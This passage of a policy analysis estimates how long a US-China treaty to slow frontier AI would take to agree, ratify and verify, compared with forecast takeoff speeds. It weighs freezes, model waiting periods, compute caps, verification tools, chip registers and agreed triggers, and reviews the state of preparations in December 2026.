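| Four years (Guest) | Under 0.01% | 0.05% | 25% |
| Three years (without the slow safeguards agreements) | Under 0.01% | 0.5% | 50% |
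| Eighteen months (the middle of the follow-up author's first guess) | 0.02% | 17% | 95% |
| Six months | 17% | 95% | Over 99% |

If fear cut the median time to signature to eighteen months, the chance of signature within a three-year takeoff would rise from one in four to near certainty, provided that both sides negotiated seriously. To reach even odds within a one-year takeoff, diplomats would have to work about four times as fast as Guest expected. Within a four-month takeoff, they would have to work twelve times as fast.

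Guest's forecast already allows for fear, so the disagreement is over how much fear speeds up an agreement, and the missile crisis may exaggerate that effect. Both leaders accepted that the missiles were there and that a nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries. The settlement covered a few dozen large objects that aircraft could photograph, and it left each side's wider weapons programme untouched. An AI agreement would require two governments to limit their most valuable technology for years because of a danger that many experts still dispute.

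Fear can also make rivals less willing to agree. The Baruch Plan failed even though American and Soviet leaders knew what atomic weapons could do. A government that thinks superintelligence is one year away may decide that winning the race is safer than trusting its rival to stop. The objection widens the range in both directions, so the figures of 5% for two years and 98% for ten are probably both too extreme.

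Fear would shorten some stages more than others. Leaders can announce a pause in a day and legislatures can hold an emergency vote, so the first three stages could shrink a lot. Verification would shrink less because technicians still have to find the chips, train inspectors and test their equipment against people trying to fool it. If diplomats worked as fast as they did in 1962, a treaty could bind the parties within weeks, but they could then spend months or years unable to tell whether the other side was complying.

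## Can the treaty stages be shortened or takeoff slowed?

Governments that expect to run out of time can try to finish the treaty faster, which reduces A + F + V, or slow AI development, which increases W. Starting verification work early could save years. The slowdowns that Anthropic had adopted or proposed by December 2026 would gain days or months.

### Working on several stages at once

Diplomats and engineers can work at the same time, which saves at most the length of the shorter job. The table applies this to estimates of four years for talks, six months for ratification, and two or five years for verification. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which fear cuts talks and ratification to eighteen months.

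| Talks and ratification | Verification work | One after the other | At the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 years | 2 years | 6.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 4.5 years | 5 years | 9.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 years | 2 years | 3.5 years | 2 years |

In the last two rows, verification takes longer than the talks, so faster diplomacy would save no more time. Real savings would be some months smaller, because installation has to wait for access. Some of the early engineering may turn out to be useless, but that seems worth accepting to save two years.

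Applying a signed treaty provisionally, before legislatures ratify it, could remove most of F.

### Freezing first and negotiating later

Governments could also freeze the dangerous activity on a few simple terms, then negotiate the detailed rules during the freeze. This wouldn't shorten the talks, but it would lengthen W by the length of the freeze. A one-year takeoff interrupted by a three-year freeze would give diplomats as much time as a four-year takeoff.

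Biologists did something similar in July 1974, when a group of them asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Seven months later they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and the US government issued official guidelines in 1976. The freeze held, but these scientists weren't military rivals, and they expected to resume soon.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 is a closer but less encouraging parallel. It covered about 34 of the 57 months between the start of formal talks and the signing of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and it may have removed some of the pressure to finish the talks. The three powers signed only after tests had resumed and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them.

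The American half of an AI freeze could come quickly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could already make companies slow down with little setup time. Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The same group's scenario, AI 2040, has an international deal before serious domestic regulation, but by August 2026 they thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation and expand from there.

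Friedman is sceptical of how AI 2040 treats American politics. In the plan, an alarmed president quickly forces AI companies to comply, reorganises computing infrastructure, negotiates inspections and commits the country for a decade. A domestic pause would only require forcing the companies to comply, which is a reason to start with one, but even that could face lawsuits and opposition in Congress.

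A country that is behind also has a reason to refuse a freeze, because a freeze would lock in its rival's lead. The AI Futures Project's proposal would address this by making AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up. This might win over China, but it would make the deal harder to get accepted in Washington.

### AI as a drafter and mediator

Guest's four-year estimate already allows for help from language models, but Guest had no measurements of how much they help, and the estimate doesn't separate out the time AI would save.

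In a 2024 study in *Science*, Google DeepMind researchers trained an AI mediator to read people's opinions on political questions and write statements that a whole group could accept. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. This is some evidence that AI can help people agree, but the participants had no secrets to protect and no government to answer to. Whether an AI mediator would shorten arms control talks is unknown.

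Past negotiations suggest that drafting usually takes little of the total time. The test-ban text took only ten days in 1963, and better drafting wouldn't have ended the Soviet walkout from the INF talks. AI might have saved more time on START I. In the years after Reykjavik, its negotiators had to work out definitions, counting rules and inspection procedures, although they also spent part of that time on disputes over missile defences and cruise missiles.

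A shared mediator would also need the trust of both sides. Chinese diplomats would be unlikely to reveal their bottom line to an American company's model, and American diplomats would be just as wary of a Chinese one. Each government would more likely use its own AI to prepare, which might help it find compromises but would also help it find objections.

### Waiting periods and training delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a direct limit on how AI speeds up its own development. A company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed one pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks.

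*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's simulation of takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
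|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. The first row is based on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has committed only to an experiment.

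A company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of which looks significant alone. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) suggests that regulators could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up. To start the waiting period, the developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact model.

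Even a strict wait delays takeoff only a little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. As an illustration, if AI's effect on research speed doubled every six months, researchers limited to a 60-day-old model would work about 20% more slowly than with the newest one, and those limited to a 14-day-old model about 5% more slowly. If, later in takeoff, the effect doubled every two months, these slowdowns would rise to about 50% and 15%. This helps explain why the same wait delays the later milestones more.

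In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day commitment inadequate and supposes there might be six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If all research stopped for 14 days in each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. The simulated 37 days is less than half of that.

Delaying a pretraining run leaves researchers even freer to keep testing ideas, improving algorithms and training existing models further. They then apply what they learned to the delayed run, so the model arrives later but is better than it would have been.

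A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has a similar weakness. Developers would agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a metric for how well a model predicts text, and wouldn't cross them until they could understand and monitor AI better. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limits would help, but less than other measures, partly because companies could game the metric.

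### Limiting the computing power for research

Cutting the computing power available for research would slow many activities at once. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year.

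A simple calculation gives a similar answer. The company in their example starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its research computing by a factor of about 4.3. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumed in the model of breakout times, research would run at about half speed.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a 2026 post by elifland and romeo, favours combining a cap with a waiting period. The cap slows research immediately, and the waiting period helps more in the long run.

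Moving computing power into safety research doesn't necessarily slow takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take this computing power either from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but it can still make AI much safer. In one case in the model, doing this early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That could justify doing it, but it wouldn't give diplomats more time.

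### The time gained and the length of each stage

The next table compares the extra time with the length of the treaty stages. The extra time is the delay to white-collar automation for the waits and one year for the cap. For agreement in principle, the table uses the median length of the five past cases. For signature it uses Guest's estimate, and for entry into force it uses the median of the eight treaties that reached that stage. Two years is an optimistic figure for verification tools that protect each side's secrets.

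| Stage | Length | Covered by a 14-day wait | Covered by a 90-day wait | Covered by a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle | 18 months from the start of talks | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| Signature | 4 years from alarm | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Entry into force | 13 months from signature | 7% | 38% | 92% |
| Working verification | 2 years from the start of work | 4% | 21% | 50% |

None of these measures would add enough time for a typical treaty stage. A 90-day wait could cover an unusually quick ratification, such as the four months that SALT I took, or the 120 days that MIRI's draft gives governments to register their chips. Extra months would therefore most help governments that have nearly finished a treaty. Enforcement has no fixed length, and a domestic slowdown would help little with it because a violator abroad could ignore the rule.

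On Guest's forecast, adding five months to a three-year takeoff raises the chance of signature from 25% to 35%, and adding a year raises it to 50%. The six-week training delay raises the chance by about a fifth of a percentage point. These figures are rough because the simulated delays come from forecasts of a much faster takeoff.

### Pacing at home or pausing to negotiate

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree that AI is advancing too fast. They disagree about whether companies can slow down enough without stopping.

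*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps that governments and companies could take in any order. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

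In November, Amodei called for legislation to slow the most advanced AI but described a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. American diplomats would then try hard to negotiate either AI 2040's deal or the halt to dangerous AI development drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

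The main disagreement is over how long safety research will take. Lifland's group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so they consider an international agreement probably necessary. If Amodei is right that one or two years would help a great deal, domestic measures alone could achieve much more.

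Gould and Bostock's results give about 2.1 days of delay for each day of the proposed 60-day wait, or about four months in total. An extra year would take a wait of about six months, and possibly longer because the gain per day falls as the wait lengthens. Lifland and colleagues have suggested making companies use models at least nine months old for AI research. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait that far, and he also supports blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. The delay from blocking models would depend on how strictly regulators applied the rule and how fast safety research progressed.

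### If a rival catches up

An American pause would last only until China caught up, unless China paused too. In Gan's earlier model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. That would give diplomats about a year, but Guest expects a signed treaty to take four. China would therefore have to join the pause, at least informally, long before the treaty was signed.

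A slowdown could last longer than a complete stop. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the United States leads China by only a few months in AI research but has about nine times as much AI computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI. The American company could therefore slow its research by almost half and still keep pace.

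A takeoff that would take one year at full American speed would take about 1.9 years at Chinese speed. With its current lead, the United States would have roughly two to two and a half years before China could finish first. Under Guest's forecast, the chance of a treaty being signed in that time is 5–13%, compared with almost none in one year.

Parrack says the argument could fail if China pooled its chips in a single project while American companies kept competing with one another, if export controls failed, or if the United States lost its lead by accident. Theft could also remove the lead almost overnight. But an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have less advanced American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal.

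In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but finds Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

The argument for pausing first therefore depends heavily on how China responds in the first few months. If China kept going, Lifland's fallback would be for American companies to develop AI as slowly as they safely could while trying to hold China back, which is close to what Amodei wants to do now.

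## What would have to exist before takeoff begins?

The available slowdowns would add only months, so most of the missing time would have to come from starting early. How early depends on how long it takes to put in place each thing a treaty needs.

### Counting back from the point of no return

Suppose the point of no return comes on the last day of takeoff, and governments finish registering their chips just before it. MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days for registration, so it would have to enter into force about four months before the end. If ratification took six months, as it did for the INF Treaty, governments would have to sign about ten months before the end. That means signing within the first two months of a one-year takeoff, or the first 26 months of a three-year takeoff.

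The next table shows when each preparation would have to start. It assumes that tools, legal powers and inspectors must be ready when the treaty enters into force, and that the text and the triggers must be ready when it is signed. The table gives a range where estimates differ.

| What has to exist | Lead time | Latest start, one-year takeoff | Latest start, three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
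| Tested tools that protect each side's secrets | 2 to 5 years | 16 to 52 months before takeoff | From 28 months before takeoff to 8 months into it |
| Register of chips and data centres | 4 months; none estimated for the tracking that comes first | 8 months into takeoff | 32 months into takeoff |
| Finished text | 11 months (New START) to 4 years (Guest) | 9 to 46 months before takeoff | From 22 months before takeoff to 15 months into it |
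| Agreed triggers for action | None estimated | Unknown | Unknown |
| Domestic legal powers | None estimated for AI; about 2 years for chemical plants | 16 months before takeoff | 8 months into takeoff |
| Trained inspectors | 6 months (INF) to 4 years (chemical weapons) | From 40 months before takeoff to 2 months into it | From 16 months before takeoff to 26 months into it |
| Channel between Washington and Beijing | None estimated for AI; 10 weeks for the 1963 hotline | Before talks start | Before talks start |

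The two years for legal powers is the time between the American law that opened chemical plants to international inspectors and the inspectors' first visit to a commercial plant. The hotline is the Washington–Moscow line, which opened in August 1963, ten weeks after the two governments agreed to set it up.

For a one-year takeoff, almost all the slow steps have to start before takeoff. For a three-year takeoff, the start date depends on which estimates are right. At the quick end of each range, governments could wait until AI was visibly taking over cognitive work, but at the slow end they would have to begin one to two years before takeoff, when the danger might still look speculative. The schedule includes no safety margin, and each month of margin added would move every date a month earlier. Governments could drop the first row if they agreed to switch data centres off.

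Some of these dates may already have passed. If takeoff ends in December 2027, as the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts imply, governments would have to sign by the end of February 2027, and negotiators as quick as New START's would have had to begin in March 2026. If takeoff ends in December 2030, as Davidson's median implies for a takeoff starting in August 2026, equally quick negotiators could wait until March 2029. Negotiators who took the four years Guest expects would have had to begin in February 2026. Engineers would have to start on the tools between August 2025 and August 2028.

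### AI 2040 as a worked sequence

AI 2040 puts dates on a schedule like this one. In the late 2020s, several sudden jumps in AI ability convince the American government that events are getting out of control. Astral Codex Ten calls these jumps "Mythos moments", after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was far better at hacking than earlier models. Analysts keep warning the president that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

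The president makes this choice in 2028 or 2029, and Kokotajlo's wish list covers the years before it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection, more AI expertise in government and limits on how companies use their computing power, such as reserving 80% of it for customers. Kokotajlo also wants the United States to either enforce its export controls or repeal them. One likely reason is that partly enforced controls encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the hardest to register.

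After the 2029 deal, the two governments start with the factories. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so governments can require them to sell only to licensed customers and can post auditors to check that they do. Investigators then trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, and the owners move them to sites that the other country can inspect. In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI ability, at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the most gifted people, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

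The monitoring technology needs one to two years of serious work, so engineers would have to start in 2027 or 2028 to have it ready when the deal begins. If they started only after the deal, human auditors would have to manage without it until 2030 or 2031. That delay is tolerable in the scenario because the deal starts with a pause on new training, which pushes back the point of no return. Much of what the table lists could then come after the deal. Governments would still need enough inspectors and enough knowledge of where the chips are to trust the pause in its first months.

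The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" but does not predict that governments will adopt it. The scenario assumes a wise American government, while other countries behave as they normally would, so it is a better test of whether China might accept such a deal than of whether the United States would offer one. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, so any such estimate is unsettled.

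The deal also has to hold for eleven years in this scenario. If the group's 48% chance of failure within ten years comes from a constant yearly risk, the deal would have a 49% chance of surviving until 2040. The chance that the whole plan works is lower, because governments have to make the deal first.

### Proposals for what to prepare first

Guest's priority was monitoring computing power, which is a sensible place to begin because nearly any limit on AI would require it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of computing power among the things governments can verify now or could verify soon. Computing power is measurable, and only a few companies have enough of it to build the most advanced systems.

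However, monitoring devices are not much use without a register of data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, describes a monitoring system that technicians could add to existing data centres without exposing their owners' secrets. A critic quoted in the draft points out that the system fails if a government can secretly build other data centres. The draft accepts this but sets the problem aside as more political than technical. Engineers could therefore finish the system and governments might still be unable to rely on it.

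Scher and colleagues at MIRI want much more to be ready, arguing that measures for negotiation and rapid adoption must exist by the time world leaders decide to act. Their report has one appendix on immediate steps towards the treaty and another on building up to it in stages. Their timetable for finding chips assumes that governments have done much of the tracking and training before the treaty takes effect. The researchers also warn that delay could make verification impossible, because AI might start improving itself quickly or the chips and the means to make them might spread too widely to track.

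The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made the most detailed proposal for the tools. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research internationally. IFP recommends 23 measures, including a verification consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The consortium would build prototypes, open test sites to companies and non-profits, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would separately develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's help.

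These proposals call for monitoring computing power, but their aims differ. Scher and colleagues' proposal is meant to prepare for halting the development of superintelligence. IFP wants governments to be able to slow the riskiest research if it proves dangerous, and also wants to extend the American lead with tighter export controls.

Those controls could help or hurt a later treaty. China might be more willing to accept a deal if it were further behind, as AI 2040 assumes. But controls also push China to make its own chips, which American auditors cannot trace through the records of Nvidia and its suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own supply, AsiaOne reported. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind, so the problem may still be small, but it will grow as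 China makes more chips.

The consortium looks like the best use of the time before takeoff, because the tools take longer to develop than anything else engineers can start on alone. A chip register would be a close second, because engineering could not make up for not knowing where the chips are.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments that refuse limits today might still agree on what would make them accept limits later. IFP suggests working out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. Once companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to serving customers. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who expects AI never to cross a threshold gives up little by promising to act if it does.

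A more ambitious trigger would start negotiations as well as a slowdown. The United States would promise now to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once a panel of experts, guided by technical and economic indicators, decided that very rapid progress had begun. Countries that could show they had also paused would send delegates to a convention to write rules for AI and for the new weapons and resources that rapid progress might bring. The pause could last longer if the delegates needed more time.

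A month is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Even the quick test-ban talks of 1963 came after eight years of work. A convention would probably succeed only if delegates arrived with a nearly finished text and some way to check that everyone had stopped. With a trigger, countries could wait to agree on a treaty, but they would still have to prepare for it early. If the trigger went off too early, politicians might not take it seriously, and if it went off too late, one country might be so far ahead that it no longer needed to bargain.

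Someone also has to measure whether AI has crossed the threshold. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, about a fifth of a one-year takeoff, and a trigger set at a doubling of pace would have been met under some of METR's reasonable methods but not others. Measurements from different organisations may also disagree. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

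Rival governments could argue over gaps like these for months. They could reduce that risk by choosing the panel, tests and method of analysis beforehand, and giving the panel permanent access to the companies.

### Preparations in December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had made the most progress on the channel, one of the cheapest items in the table. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue just before the September summit in Washington. At the summit, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

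Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

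IFP wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Exchanging test methods would be a first step towards the guidelines, but it falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military rivalry, but that modest steps could lead to closer ties later.

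The tools were further behind. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that a research field is now working on the basic components and on pilot systems. But when Amodo reviewed AI 2040's verification method, it found four of 17 engineering tasks active, six not started and seven not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one of the devices. Amodo would benefit from more spending on this work, but the low number of active tasks fits the other evidence that the field is small and new.

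Governments had no shared register of chips. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Licence records could help locate some American chips, but not Chinese ones. MIRI's draft could serve as a starting text, but neither the US nor China had published its own, and the two had not agreed on a trigger for stopping AI development.

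Legal powers and inspectors existed only in a weak, domestic form. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, but its commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The auditors could learn how to inspect an AI company, which would shorten training later. But a voluntary accord gives nobody a right of entry, and auditors hired by American companies would not reassure the Chinese government.

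Britain's proposed Manchester Compact was at an even earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would seek it during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks could help with verification, but the compact would probably be only an agreement in principle. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported. Waiting for them could delay the legal powers, which may take about two years to put into practice.

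### The objection that early rules would be wrong

Rules that governments write before they understand a technology can quickly go out of date. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than developers had already used for models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). If algorithms improve threefold a year, after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10^24 did at the start. The unchanged rule would allow models with about twice the effective compute of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, both of which were over the original limit.

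Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. Governments could change the limit during negotiations or after the treaty took effect. Such changes could fix a number that is slightly wrong, but they would help less if the treaty limited the wrong thing, for example if small training runs or work done after training became the main source of danger.

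The forecast behind the preparations could also be wrong. IFP says that full automation of AI research might only sustain the current rate of progress, and that a shortage of data could slow it. What AI learns from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might also not transfer to messier work. If the experts and superforecasters who expect the decisive milestone around 2050 are right, many inspectors trained in 2027 will have retired by then, and the devices they trained on will not fit the chips in use.

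The usual reply is that tools and drafts keep options open without binding anyone. IFP says it chose measures that would be worth having even if AI research is never automated, such as better defences against cyberattacks. The cost is also small. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, around 0.02% of what the United States was spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking in early 2026. IFP adds that unprepared governments may respond badly to a frightening incident, for example by banning all new data centres, which would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

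This is a good argument for building the tools, training people and writing drafts, although even those could do some harm. A rival could use a register of data centres to choose targets, and a government could use monitoring equipment against companies or people it disliked. IFP itself wants to avoid creating a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse.

The reply doesn't work as well for triggers and legal powers, because their purpose is to bind people. Legislatures could make inspection powers take effect only when a treaty enters into force, so a mistaken forecast would do little harm. Triggers are harder to get right. Governments could let each one expire after a year or two unless they renewed it, which would force them to update the threshold, but a government that had changed its mind could then abandon its promise by letting the trigger expire.
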